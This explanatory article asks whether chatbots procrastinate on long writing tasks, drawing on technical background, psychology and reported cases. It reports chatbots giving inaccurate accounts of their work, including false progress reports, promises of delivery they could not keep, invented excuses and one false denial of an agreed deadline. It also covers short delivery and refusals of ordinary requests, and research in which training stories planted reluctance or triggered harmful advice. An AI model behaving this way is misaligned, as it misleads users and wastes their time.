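# Do chatbots procrastinate and make excuses when asked for long creative writing?

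## How a chatbot writes a long text, and what would count as procrastination

A chatbot is a program that answers written messages with text. Two widely used examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Each runs on a large language model, a mathematical system that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous body of writing. People use chatbots for emails, computer code, homework and fiction, and some ask for a novel, a screenplay or a 10,000-word story in a single request. Since 2023, users have reported that some chatbots declined such requests, while others produced a fraction of the text, promised the rest for later, or explained at length why they had delivered nothing.

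The pattern resembles how a human writer behaves after missing a deadline. How close the resemblance is depends on how chatbots produce text and on what counts as procrastination.

### Producing an answer

A language model works in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Three English words take roughly four tokens, so a 10,000-word story takes about 13,000. To begin an answer, the model processes the whole conversation so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one, usually with some randomness that favours the likelier tokens, and adds it to the text. The model then runs again on the extended text, and this repeats about 13,000 times to produce the story. Many current models first write out some reasoning, which may include a plan for the story, but they produce the plan in the same way and have no finished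 draft stored anywhere.

The vocabulary includes an end token, which stands for no word and ends the answer when the software picks it. The software can pick it at any step, but its probability is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and high after a satisfying last line. A long story contains many places where the text could plausibly stop, such as the end of a scene. As an invented example, suppose a story has 40 such places and the end token has a 5% chance at each. The chance of getting past all 40 is 0.95 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 13%. In real models the chance may be higher or lower, because the probabilities depend on the context, including the length the user asked for. But even a small chance of stopping at each place makes long answers rare if there are enough such places.

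Programmers who build on Claude can see why an answer stopped. The labels in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* include a natural ending, a cap on length, a full context window and a refusal. Refusals come from safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content. If a model writes two paragraphs about why it cannot produce a novel and then stops, the answer would normally be labeled a natural ending. The programmer can tell from this label that no cap intervened, but not whether the user got the novel.

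A turn is everything a chatbot does between receiving a user's message and handing control back. In an ordinary chatbot, computation ends with the turn, so no work on the story happens between messages. When the user writes again, the model processes the stored conversation and starts producing tokens from there. Anthropic warns programmers that sending Claude's finished answer back with nothing added can yield an empty response, and suggests adding a new message such as "Please continue".

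### Two limits on length

The output limit is the most tokens the provider allows in one answer. The context window is all the text a model can take into account at once, including both the conversation and its answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, a leading one in 2026, with up to 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of a million tokens and the same output limit for the company's models. At four tokens to three words, 128,000 tokens is about 96,000 words, the length of a full novel. A 10,000-word story would use about a tenth of the limit.

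Older models could write far less in one answer. The April 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could take in 128,000 tokens but give back only 4,096 at a time, or about 3,000 words. It could not have written a 10,000-word story in a single answer, however the request was worded, though four answers in a row might have held one. The date and the model therefore matter a good deal in judging a complaint. The company that runs a chatbot can also set a cap below the provider's limit, and users may have no way of seeing it. An answer that hits a cap typically breaks off, often in mid-sentence, whereas one that wraps up neatly after 1,500 words has stopped because the model produced the end token.

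### Where the probabilities come from

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model is given a very large body of text, including books, websites and forum discussions. This text contains finished novels as well as many apologies from people who had not finished theirs. The model predicts each next token, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual token, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. After trillions of these steps, the result is a base model, which continues whatever document it is given. If the document is a request for a story, the base model may write the story, a second request, or a forum reply telling the first person to write their own.

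Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It commonly begins with example conversations in which people or other models have written good answers to requests. The model learns to predict these answers token by token, much as in pretraining. This trains it to answer requests, and to do so in a similar tone and format. It also learns where to end an answer, because each example answer finishes with the end token.

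Later in post-training, the developer usually trains the model using reward. The model writes answers to many requests, and a scoring system gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward. The score may come from people comparing answers, from a second model that imitates their preferences, or from an automatic check such as running code. The training software then makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable. The procedure doesn't require the model to want the reward. It strengthens whatever scored well, regardless of why. If graders happened to prefer a confident promise to a plain admission of failure, training would make promises more common, whether or not anyone intended that.

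### Five behaviours under one name

Complaints about lazy or procrastinating chatbots lump together at least five behaviours. In the invented examples below, a user asks for a 10,000-word story about a lighthouse keeper.

| Behaviour | Example | What an observer has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Declining | "A story of that length is more than I can write", followed by three tips for writing one | Whether the answer contains any real part of the story |
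| Short delivery | A complete tale of 1,400 words, with a title and a closing line | The word count against the request |
| Empty commitment | "I'll write it tonight and send it to you tomorrow morning" | Whether the chatbot has any means of running again and sending it |
| False progress report | "The first 6,000 words are done and I'm polishing the ending" | Whether those words exist anywhere |
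| Excuse | "Sorry for the wait, the file kept failing to upload" | Whether the answer offers a reason for the missing story; the truth of the reason is a separate matter |

A single answer can contain several of these behaviours, and the same behaviour can have different causes. Declining may be over-refusal, where the model turns down a harmless request it could have met, or an accurate statement about a small output limit.

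The term "empty commitment" comes from *Empty Commitments* by Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), which measured how often models make such promises. They define it as a promise to act after the turn ends that nothing in the chatbot's tools or setup can carry out. An observer can therefore identify one from the chatbot's configuration, without waiting to see whether the story arrives. The definition excludes promises that depend on the user's next message. A chatbot that can't act by itself can still reasonably offer, "Say 'continue' and I'll write the second chapter," because it will run again when the user writes.

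Some assistants can act later, so "you'll have it tomorrow" can be true. A scheduler, a tool that starts the model again at a set time, is enough to make the promise possible. Tang and colleagues sensibly add that the model has to call the scheduler in the same turn, since otherwise nothing will make the delivery happen. OpenAI's *Async tool calling* describes a narrower arrangement, in which the model continues its answer while an application runs a slow job, and the application has to send the result back in a later request. OpenAI separately offers a background mode for generating the answer itself. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement advertises the earlier Claude Fable 5 for asynchronous tasks that last days. A user who reads a promise of later delivery in a chat window often cannot tell which kind of system wrote it.

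### What procrastination requires

The standard psychological definition of procrastination comes from *The Nature of Procrastination*, Piers Steel's 2007 review of the research. A person procrastinates by voluntarily delaying something they intend to do, despite expecting to be worse off for the delay. Steel starts with delay, which is part of all earlier definitions. He adds intention because at any moment a person is not doing thousands of possible things, and it would be strange to call all of them postponed. Requiring intention also excludes someone who planned to wait from the start. Expecting to be worse off makes the delay irrational, which distinguishes procrastination from waiting for a good reason.

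In *Overcoming Procrastination through Planning*, Wieber and Gollwitzer also make explicit that procrastination requires an opportunity to act. A student who put off reading a chapter procrastinated only if they had the book and enough time. Wieber and Gollwitzer also count stopping halfway, so a chatbot that starts a story and leaves the rest for later could still be procrastinating.

It is hard to establish that a chatbot intends to do something. A model can produce the sentence "I'll write the whole story", but it may have learned that sentence as the customary reply to a request. Better evidence of intention would be that such sentences predict what follows, for example that a model that has planned twelve scenes writes all twelve when it gets the chance. Wieber and Gollwitzer point out that forgetting does not count as procrastination in people. Something roughly similar happens in a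 chatbot when a long conversation pushes the original request out of the context window, because the model then has no request left to put off.

Ability is easier to test. To show that a model could have written the 10,000 words, the same model under the same limits would have to write them after a minor change, such as rephrasing the request. If it never does so under any phrasing, the simpler explanation is that it can't.

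The "voluntary" part of voluntary delay is easier to check than the delay. An answer is voluntary in a thin sense if it stopped at the end token, with room to spare, and no filter or cap stepped in. Steel notes that nobody can irrationally delay every task at once, so a procrastinator must be favouring some other activity. Scientific American's *Procrastinating Again?* describes a lawyer who spent 40 hours avoiding a task of about two minutes, at one point by watching a movie. An ordinary chatbot does nothing between turns, and it won't write the story later unless the user writes again. It can only put something else in place of the story within the turn, by writing an apology, an outline or a string of questions.

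A fair objection is that a person who puts a job off until tomorrow has procrastinated even if tomorrow never comes, because what counts is what the person meant to do. That seems right, but the case that chatbots procrastinate then depends entirely on intention, the part with the least evidence.

To meet the remaining condition for procrastination, the model would have to predict that stopping now makes the outcome worse by the standard it is working to, and then stop anyway. Asking it afterwards is not much help, because it can readily write that a missing story will annoy the user, having learned this from its training texts, whether or not it predicted this when it stopped. And if training gave higher scores to short answers, then stopping early was not worse by the standard that shaped the model, and the behaviour would be closer to a learned habit than to procrastination.

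### What makes something an excuse

Psychologists use the word "excuse" more broadly than in ordinary speech, where it often means a lie. *'I couldn't have known'* (Markman and Tetlock, 2000) takes its definition from earlier work by Snyder and Higgins, in which a person who makes an excuse shifts the cause of a bad outcome from something central to their sense of self to something less threatening. For example, "I failed because I didn't study" hurts less than "I failed because I'm not clever enough". The speaker admits that something went wrong but plays down their responsibility for it, for instance by blaming chance or a lack of opportunity. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa gives a similar account, as summarised by the University of Cambridge, in which the person pleads that the plan was morally fine but something went wrong in carrying it out.

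None of this makes an excuse false. According to *Motivated explanation*, a psychological review, excuses can be sincere attempts to explain oneself. But in *Explaining Failures At Work*, American undergraduates recalled how they had explained their own shortcomings in jobs, and they had told the truth 45% of the time. They rated their false explanations as more believable than their true ones, so plausibility is a poor guide to the real cause even when the speaker is human.

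Most of the definition also fits a chatbot. The user can see that the story is missing, that the chatbot acknowledges this, and that it blames a failed upload. The user can't see whether the chatbot is protecting its self-esteem or standing, which is the motive in the definition. In people, that motive at least leaves traces in behaviour. Markman and Tetlock had 163 students choose one of three car companies to invest in, and told some of them to expect an interview about their decision. Those who expected the interview, and had received no warning of the setback that later hit their company, made an average of 1.60 excuses each, while the other groups averaged between 0.30 and 0.92. A similar experiment on a chatbot could vary how insistently the user demands an explanation and count the excuses. If excuses rose with insistence, that would show that the behaviour tracks social pressure as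 it does in people, though a model could reproduce that pattern from human text without having any self-esteem to protect.

### Behaviour and reluctance

Word counts, logs and configuration files can show whether the five behaviours occur. Whether anything in the model amounts to reluctance is a separate question, but the vocabulary of the subject tends to blur the two. For example, *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models dropped whole sections of answers to multi-part requests, which is short delivery, and concluded that the models can write at length but "choose not to unless strongly prompted". That they choose is an interpretation, since a slightly higher probability of the end token would produce the same missing sections.

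Steel found that the unpleasantness of a task is among the strong and consistent predictors of procrastination in people. The closest equivalent to reluctance in a model would be an internal state that grows stronger when the request is long or tedious, and that changes the length of the answer when researchers turn it up or down. Researchers would have to measure inside the model to find such a state, because a chatbot produces a sentence like "I've been dreading this chapter" by the same process as the rest of its text. Even a state that works this way need not involve any feeling of reluctance. Anthropic has begun to include a model welfare assessment in its published safety reports, such as the one for Claude Mythos Preview, but a user's complaint about a missing novel can be accurate whatever such assessments find.

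## Reported cases since 2023

The first widely reported complaints were more about computer code than fiction. In November and December 2023, some developers found that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, returned incomplete programs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ships less lazy GPT-4 model and lowers prices for GPT-3.5*. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* mentions other users whose tasks it refused outright after Thanksgiving. Users called the model "lazy" for a range of problems. Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, describes a chatbot that said it couldn't browse the internet, although it could. After the user typed "yes you can", browsing apparently worked again. Nagpaul also quotes a Reddit user who asked for three or four sentences and got ten, so some of the anger was about responses that were longer or shorter than requested,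 rather than about avoiding work.

On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the complaints in a post on ChatGPT's official X account. The company wrote that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November, that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional", and that it was looking into a fix. An update on 11 November could explain complaints from the end of that month, if users took a couple of weeks to notice, but not any made before the update. The model may also have stayed the same while people asked more of it, as someone replying to the post suggested. Nagpaul quotes another post, attributed to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, saying that separate training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different personalities and refusal behaviour. If so, a model could become lazier without anyone intending it.

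Others suspected that OpenAI had a motive, since long answers use more computing power. Semafor's Louise Matsakis pointed out that a lazier chatbot saves the company money. That gives OpenAI a reason to tolerate short answers, but it isn't evidence that the company shortened them on purpose. The developer Rob Lynch tested whether the model wrote less when told it was December.

On 25 January 2024, OpenAI released a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness' where the model doesn't complete a task" (*New embedding models and API updates*, 2024). On 4 February, Altman wrote that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy". OpenAI published no figures from before and after, and The Decoder noted that it gave no details of what it had fixed, so outsiders did not learn what had caused the problem or how well the fix worked.

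None of these reports involves a promise to finish later. That behaviour is at the centre of a case from the end of 2024.

### The screenplay

The film director Nenad Cicin-Sain heard an executive say that the next ChatGPT would be good enough to replace screenwriters entirely. He decided to have ChatGPT write his next screenplay, a drama about a politician who relies on AI for every decision, and to make a film about the experience. He expected a script as soon as he had written the prompts.

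Semafor's *Why filmmaker Nenad Cicin-Sain fired his AI screenwriter* (2024) recounts that ChatGPT asked for two to four weeks to write a screenplay. Cicin-Sain thought it might really take that long to process, and asked whether two weeks would be enough. ChatGPT agreed and said it would update him "at the end of each day" on the outline and scene breakdown. The next day he wrote, "You never updated me." ChatGPT apologised and promised to get the job done, but sent nothing the following day either. He kept asking, and ChatGPT gave a new excuse each time.

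ChatGPT then claimed that it "hadn't committed to a clear deadline for delivering the screenplay" and that most of the conversation had been brainstorming and outlining. Cicin-Sain, who by then no longer expected a screenplay, asked it to count the times he had requested a delivery date and the times it had missed one. He opened a new chat with a different film idea and got the same result. His friend Thomas Benham, the founder of an AI startup, doubted the story until the same thing happened to him.

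Because the behavior was repeated, a single corrupted conversation is unlikely to explain it. The repetition is weaker evidence of how readily ChatGPT behaved this way, because Benham had heard the story before he tried it and Semafor doesn't give the wording of his request. If he asked when the script would be ready, he had already suggested to ChatGPT that it would take time.

The chatbot could not have kept its promise of daily updates, because nothing in an ordinary chat could start the model again at the end of the day. The denial is harder to classify, because it works as an excuse by blaming the missing script on an unclear agreement, but it is also a false statement about the conversation, which Cicin-Sain could check by scrolling up. If the early messages were no longer in the context window, the model had no access to the agreement when it wrote the denial. Only OpenAI could have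 looked into that, and it declined to comment on why the chatbot behaved as it did.

There is slightly better evidence of what ChatGPT could have written in late 2024. Cicin-Sain got short scenes from it, most of which he thought read like the work of grade schoolers. Semafor's reporter gave it his own science-fiction story and got 20 pages of screenplay, mostly bad, with revisions arriving in seconds. A feature script is commonly about 100 pages, so ChatGPT could produce a sizeable part of a poor screenplay while the user watched, and the two weeks served no purpose.

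Cicin-Sain remarked that human screenwriters often do the same thing. The difference he saw was that a studio has someone to hold accountable.

### Waiting for files

Users of OpenAI's forum described similar waits. In *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does*, Andrew complains that GPT-4o, which he used for programming, kept saying it would return with finished work but never did. One person in the thread recommended asking "How's it going?", which usually got the model back to the task. Another spent two days prodding the model this way and received only more promises, each for "the next message".

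In April 2025 a novelist on the same forum asked ChatGPT to correct typos, grammar and flow in chapters uploaded as text files. According to *ChatGPT Plus Incapable of Editing Novel Chapter Files (TXT)*, the chatbot replied "I have everything I need! Getting started!" but produced nothing for three hours. When the novelist asked for status reports, it sent dead links, empty files or the original chapter unchanged, followed by long apologies. This went on for two days. The novelist's instructions probably made things worse, because they forbade any "live or in-session editing" and asked for "offline batch mode", which ChatGPT could only pretend to do. Another user explained that ChatGPT does nothing between messages, and advised deleting those lines and sending one chapter at a time. In Cicin-Sain's case, the chatbot itself brought up the delay.

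In 2025, a Reddit user called Emotional_Stranger_5 was mocked for asking how to download a 487 MB book that ChatGPT had never made. PC Gamer's *'I have been fooled'* reports that the user had spent two and a half months adapting stories from Indian mythology as a gift for local children, and wanted ChatGPT to smooth the prose and add illustrations. For 16 days, ChatGPT kept saying that it was building up 700 illustrated pages, and the user believed it. The user then decided to do the job one page at a time and to trust only files that had actually arrived.

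PC Gamer's reporter wondered whether anyone could be taken in for two weeks, and asked ChatGPT for an illustrated *Moby-Dick*. ChatGPT asked for the text and his preferred style and format, then made a downloadable PDF of a sample page with placeholders for the pictures. When he asked for the whole book, it asked more about his preferences. It wrote that "advanced PDF generation tools are temporarily unavailable" and that he could settle further details while he waited. The excuse looks doubtful because the chatbot had just made a PDF, though some tool may have been down.

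### Two jobs that got done in the end

In early 2026 the AI editor of TechRadar uploaded nine photographs of printed tables to ChatGPT because he wanted their roughly 250 entries in a spreadsheet. The tables listed Britain's first registered black belts in Brazilian jiu-jitsu. According to TechRadar's *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this*, ChatGPT mentioned that Google Docs could extract the text, but strongly recommended doing the transcription itself. It said its next message would contain the download link. When he asked an hour later how much longer it would take, it answered, "About 2–3 hours."

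The next day there was still nothing, and when he asked why, ChatGPT wrote that it couldn't work in the background once a turn had ended. It also wrote, in the same reply, that his question about timing had "paused the build". The two statements contradict each other, since a job that never ran between messages couldn't be paused. After a few more failed attempts, it wrote that it should have stopped earlier and explained the limit. He finally had it transcribe one page at a time, about 28 entries each, and assembled the spreadsheet himself. All 250 short entries would probably have fitted into one long answer. Reading nine dense photographs accurately is a separate problem, which the editor considered serious.

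In *Is Your New Proofreader Out To Destroy Humankind?*, the novelist Tim Chapman describes asking ChatGPT to flag punctuation errors in two novels for older children that he had just finished. It replied that the job would take several hours and that it would message him. No message came. Chapman kept asking about progress for three days, and ChatGPT always replied that it would be done in "another hour or two". When he asked whether it was being honest with him, it replied that it hadn't started, that it was not designed for long-term analysis, and that it felt regret and shame. He told it to do the work right away, and it finished in less than five minutes.

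Chapman's case looks most like procrastination, because the same chatbot did the same job as soon as he insisted. That also makes the remark about long-term analysis look like a poor explanation for the three days. But much depends on what the chatbot produced in those five minutes, since a list of twenty misplaced commas from the opening chapters would also have looked like a finished job. A reader asked below the article whether the proofreading was any good, and Chapman doesn't say in his account.

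The table sorts the cases by the five behaviours. A dash means that the published account doesn't describe that behaviour.

| Case | Declining | Short delivery | Empty commitment | False progress report | Excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 complaints, 2023 | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Screenplay, 2024 | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Novel chapters, 2025 | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| 487 MB book, 2025 | – | – | – | Yes | – |
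| *Moby-Dick* test, 2025 | – | Yes | Implied | – | Yes |
| Transcription, 2026 | At the end | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proofreading | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In almost none of the cases reported after 2023 did a chatbot simply decline the request. ChatGPT did tell the TechRadar editor plainly what it couldn't do, but only after he had lost a day. If it had told him at the start, that would have been an ordinary case of declining, and he would have lost only a minute.

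### How far the anecdotes go

These cases don't show how common the behaviour is, because a chatbot that delivers a story on request doesn't make the news, and people share the funniest failures most. Measuring a rate requires a fixed set of requests. Tang and colleagues used such a set and found failures in 45.9% of replies from four small models and 4.4% from a leading one when the models had no tools and no information about their own setup.

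The same researchers looked for suitable requests in two public collections of real chats, but rejected every candidate on review. They concluded that people ask chatbots to produce text and hardly ever to act later. Empty commitments could still be common in practice, because a chatbot can introduce the delay itself, as happened when Cicin-Sain and Chapman asked for text or for work on a text. To count such cases, someone would have to search the replies in those collections rather than the requests.

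Most of the accounts identify the chatbot only as "ChatGPT". Andrew names GPT-4o, but Semafor, TechRadar and Chapman don't specify a model, and nobody outside OpenAI could see the settings or any cap on length, so it's impossible to tell whether Chapman's chatbot and Cicin-Sain's were the same system. Five of the jobs were editing, illustration or transcription. These resemble creative writing in length and tedium, but the model was given the source material and didn't have to invent a plot.

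### Complaints about current models

Users were still calling chatbots lazy in the second half of 2026. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026) collected Reddit posts from about two days in late August. A three-year user of Perplexity, an AI search service, wrote that its answers had become "way shorter", and others found Claude terse. The anonymous blog warns that annoyed people on forums are not a representative sample. The complaints it quotes are about searches, files and coding limits rather than fiction.

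In September a journalist asked Google's AI for ten paragraphs and 500 words on what reviewers thought of a product. New Atlas' *Google AI turns on its maker in a brutally candid interview* reports that the AI kept returning the same short summary, however often the journalist corrected it. An output limit is not a plausible cause, since every current model can easily produce 500 words.

GPT-6.2 Astra drew similar complaints in November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the company Every, whose staff test new models on their own work. They found that Astra "stopped too soon" when asked to build whole programs, and judged it a step back for writing. One user who does mathematics with Astra wrote that it "flat out refused" his requests at first, and that an update fixed this. The pattern is close to that of the winter of 2023, when the fix was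 also unexplained.

The most telling recent case for fiction is Corn (2026), *I asked AI to write a novel. It's not so bad*. Corn gave Claude a short plot about a failed novelist who secretly uses a chatbot. A few minutes later Claude presented a "fifteen-chapter novel" of 6,000 words. When Corn objected that this was much too short, Claude agreed, wrote that a proper novel would have 70,000 to 90,000 words, and offered to expand it. Corn replied "Please do that", and several minutes later he had about 48,000 words in 41 chapters. He stopped there, although Claude had told him what it would take to reach 80,000, and judged that the book "isn't so bad".

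Claude's first attempt was short delivery, at less than a tenth of the length Claude itself gave for a novel. Claude could have written more, since it wrote eight times as much after one polite sentence. *Why Does ChatGPT Write a "One-Line Novel"?*, a 2025 forum post, describes requests for a 1,000-page novel that ChatGPT answered with a single line. A thousand pages is at least 250,000 words, well over twice what the leading models of 2026 can put into one answer, so no model could have complied in one go. But one line is far below any limit, and another user in the thread reported making whole books by requesting them in parts.

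Corn received no deadline or excuses, and none of the other complaints from these months describes waiting days for work that didn't exist. Engadget's *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT*, published in late November, lists invented sources and forgotten instructions among the faults that remain after GPT-6, but not putting off work. This is modest evidence that the long false waits have become rarer, at least in ChatGPT, though a magazine's list can easily miss a fault that appears only when someone asks for a 700-page book.

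## The view that chatbots imitate human writers

Cicin-Sain remarked that human screenwriters often do the same thing, and ChatGPT may have been imitating them when it asked for two weeks. A language model learns to write from text that people wrote. People who have agreed to write something long tend to ask for time, report progress and apologise, so a model trained to continue their text may produce the same sentences when a user asks it for a long piece.

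### The part of the commissioned writer

This explanation relies on a detailed account of chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). Before a conversation starts, the software adds a hidden text that introduces the chatbot and may include sample dialogue. The model then continues the document in whatever way its training text makes plausible, which usually means replying as the character described would. Shanahan and colleagues call this role-play. The model draws its roles from the novels, screenplays, biographies and interview transcripts in its training text. Their examples are the rejected lover and the computer that attacks humans to protect itself, but the writer who is late with a manuscript is also a stock character.

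They prefer a comparison with improvised theatre, because the model doesn't settle on a character in advance. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, fails to guess it and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, so it can't have picked one at the start. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that promises an outline by Friday may have no outline in mind, and no settled plan for whether its character will turn out to be reliable.

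A user can also test a chatbot's promise by regenerating the reply. Shanahan and colleagues expect the answers to vary widely when a model is making something up, and to be nearly identical when it is repeating an error it absorbed in training. Suppose a user regenerates the reply to "When will the script be ready?" twenty times. A mixture of "tonight", "Friday" and "in a month" would mean the model had improvised the date, while twenty answers of "two weeks" would suggest it had learned how long scripts take and was applying that to itself. A model playing a deceiver might also be consistent, but its story should change with what the user already knows, for example if the user mentions that chatbots do nothing between messages.

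On this account, the probability of a reply is an average over all the characters who might be speaking, weighted by how well each fits the conversation so far. Suppose, for example, that after a request for a screenplay the weights are 90% for an AI that starts writing at once and 10% for a freelancer who asks for time. The user then writes, "Would two weeks be enough?" If people ask freelancers that question 20 times as often as they ask software, the odds of the freelancer rise from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of about 69%. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model represents characters internally in this way, so the calculation describes only what replies to expect.

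The view does help explain why the false waits went on for so long. Each promise stayed in the conversation and made the next reply more likely to sound like a late freelancer's. People send messages like "You never updated me" to someone who is behind with their work, and the usual answer is an apology and a new promise. However, Cicin-Sain got the same result in a new chat, which should have removed the effect of the earlier promises. Either the wording of his request suggested a freelancer again, or the chatbot was already fairly likely to reply like one at the start of a chat.

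Chatbots' training text is full of finished novels, so the imitation view has to explain why they would stall when asked to write one. The best explanation available is that a request for a novel and the novel itself almost never appear in the same document. An email thread about a commission goes on to discuss the length, fee and delivery date, while the finished book appears elsewhere without the request. But someone who asks a forum for a limerick or a short piece of code often gets it in the next post. A model trained on such documents would learn to answer small requests with the thing requested and large ones with conversation about it. This is an inference about how people write, not a measurement of any training set, but it fits the reported stalling, which happens mostly on long jobs.

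### What assistants borrow from people

The role-play paper is about base models, and Shanahan and colleagues warn that further training might blur the distinction between the model and the characters it plays. ChatGPT has had a lot of further training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) at Anthropic make the fullest attempt to extend the account to such systems. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. When people talk to a chatbot, they are mostly talking to this character.

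Some of the evidence for this view comes from chatbots describing themselves in ways that could only be true of a human. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products "in person", and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes said that it had run code on its own MacBook Pro, and blamed errors on copying a number off the screen by hand. Both closely resemble the reported cases, since Claude made a promise it couldn't keep and o3 combined a false progress report with an excuse. It is very hard to see why a developer would train a model to claim that it owned a laptop, so that detail, at least, probably came from human text.

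Apologies are weaker evidence that chatbots imitate human writers, because the words alone don't show where the model learned them. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly encourage it to express emotions such as distress or joy, and they conclude that the model is predicting how a person would react. But Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the same idea, acknowledges some truth in the simpler explanation that developers train assistants to seem human, since the company trains Claude to be conversational and warm. An apology for a missing chapter could come from novelists' letters, customer service emails or the example answers used in post-training.

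The phrase "human writers" may also be too narrow. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a view in which post-training builds the assistant from fragments of many speakers rather than adopting a single one. Cicin-Sain's exchange seems to fit this view. A screenwriter might ask for two to four weeks, but an offer to report "at the end of each day" sounds more like a project manager, and the later claim that there had never been a clear deadline sounds like part of a contract dispute.

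Some evidence from inside models suggests that the character can change during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers recorded a model's internal activity while it played various characters and used the recordings to measure how close it was to the Assistant at any point. When Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, talked to a simulated user in emotional distress, it moved away from the Assistant over the conversation. A long, friendly discussion of a film might also move the model away from the Assistant and closer to a human collaborator, though a director pressing for a script is in a different situation from a person in distress.

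Drift can't explain everything, because ChatGPT itself asked Cicin-Sain for the two to four weeks, before he had begun to chase it. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that post-training gives the Assistant a special position among the characters inside the model. If so, the character of a human freelancer should have little influence on a modern chatbot at the start of a conversation, which makes an immediate request for two weeks harder to explain. A defender of the imitation view can reply that the Assistant is itself made of human material, and that a helpful professional might well need time for a big job. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the view difficult to refute, since the view would fit a chatbot that started work at once equally well. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

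### Talk about delay and delay itself

An author might email an editor on 3 March, "You'll have the chapter by the 10th," and on the 24th, "I'm so sorry about this." The three weeks between the messages appear in the text as a date at most. During pretraining, the model has to predict the second message from the first, so it learns that apologies tend to follow promises. It gets no practice in waiting, because the text skips the wait and mostly omits what the author did instead of writing, such as watching films.

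A model can therefore learn how people talk about delay without learning to delay. This makes imitation a good explanation for empty commitments, false progress reports and excuses, which consist entirely of words. Imitation isn't needed to explain the delay itself, because an ordinary chatbot does no work between turns.

The view fits less well when a chatbot delivers a text much shorter than requested. When Claude gave Corn a 6,000-word "novel", it made no promises or excuses, and it is unclear which human writer it would have been imitating. Published novels are long, so a model that imitated novelists would produce long books. Synopses, school assignments and sample chapters are also common in human text, and a model might have learned to treat a request for a novel as a request for one of those. In that case it would be imitating a format, which has no connection with procrastination.

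Some writing does record delays. Writers who publish fiction online in instalments often add a note apologising for a late chapter, and diaries and letters describe weeks in which nothing got written. The serial writer's apology usually appears directly above the late chapter, so a model trained on it would learn to apologise and then deliver. From a notice that a story is on hiatus, with nothing after it, the model would learn to announce a delay and then write nothing more. Counting both kinds of note in an openly available training set would be a fairly easy way to test the imitation view.

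Talk and behaviour are not completely separate, though. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers further trained existing assistants on short stories about human characters. In one experiment, the stories showed a helper giving correct advice about spreadsheets. The helper never complained, but the narration hinted at dislike, for instance by describing fingers that paused over the keyboard when a spreadsheet task came up. The researchers used two other models to remove any story that stated the preference outright. After training on 4,000 of these stories, the assistant, a version of the Chinese model Kimi-K2.6, was less likely to choose a spreadsheet task when the alternative was giving emotional support. No character in the stories had turned down a task, so the model had gone from reading descriptions of reluctance to acting reluctantly itself.

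That is the best evidence that a model could pick up an aversion to long jobs from reading about people who have one, but it doesn't show that the aversion would stop a model from delivering a screenplay. The training stories were consistent in a way that text on the web isn't, and their characters still did the disliked work properly. The training changed which of two tasks the model chose, whereas someone who asks for a novel offers no alternative.

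Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* suggests that a model can learn a behavior that appears in only a small share of its training stories. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, including 100 in which a helpful character began to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Without those 100 stories, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. If a rare but distinctive trigger is enough, a request for a very long text could also be one. Assistants also took on more from characters who resembled them, such as helpful and polite ones, than from dismissive ones. By that logic, a courteous professional who is running late would influence a chatbot more than a rude one who avoids work, and the chatbots in the reported cases seem to have acted like the courteous professional.

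### The December test

The imitation view got an unusually direct test in December 2023. A ChatGPT user called Mike Swoopskee had playfully suggested that the model might have learned from its training text that people slow down in December and put off bigger projects until the new year (Science Times, 2023). This became known as the winter break hypothesis. It could be tested because the hidden text before a conversation often includes the date.

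Rob Lynch, then head of product at a legal data company, repeatedly asked GPT-4 Turbo to complete code for a machine learning task without using ready-made libraries. The system prompt, the part of the hidden text that a programmer can write, said that it was May in half of the runs and December in the other half. Willison (2023) quotes his results, which covered 477 answers for each month and averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December. Using a t-test, Lynch estimated that a gap this large would turn up less than 2.28 times in ten million if the date made no difference. TechRadar's *AI might take a ‘winter break’* credits Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, with the interpretation that the model had learned from people to do less in December.

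The gap is 212 characters, or 4.9%, which is perhaps five lines of code. With two groups of 477, a probability that small means the averages were about 5.2 standard errors apart, or about a third of a standard deviation. The standard deviation would then be about 630 characters, so answers to the same prompt with the same date varied by much more than the gap between the months. If the lengths followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen December answer would still be longer than a randomly chosen May answer about 41% of the time.

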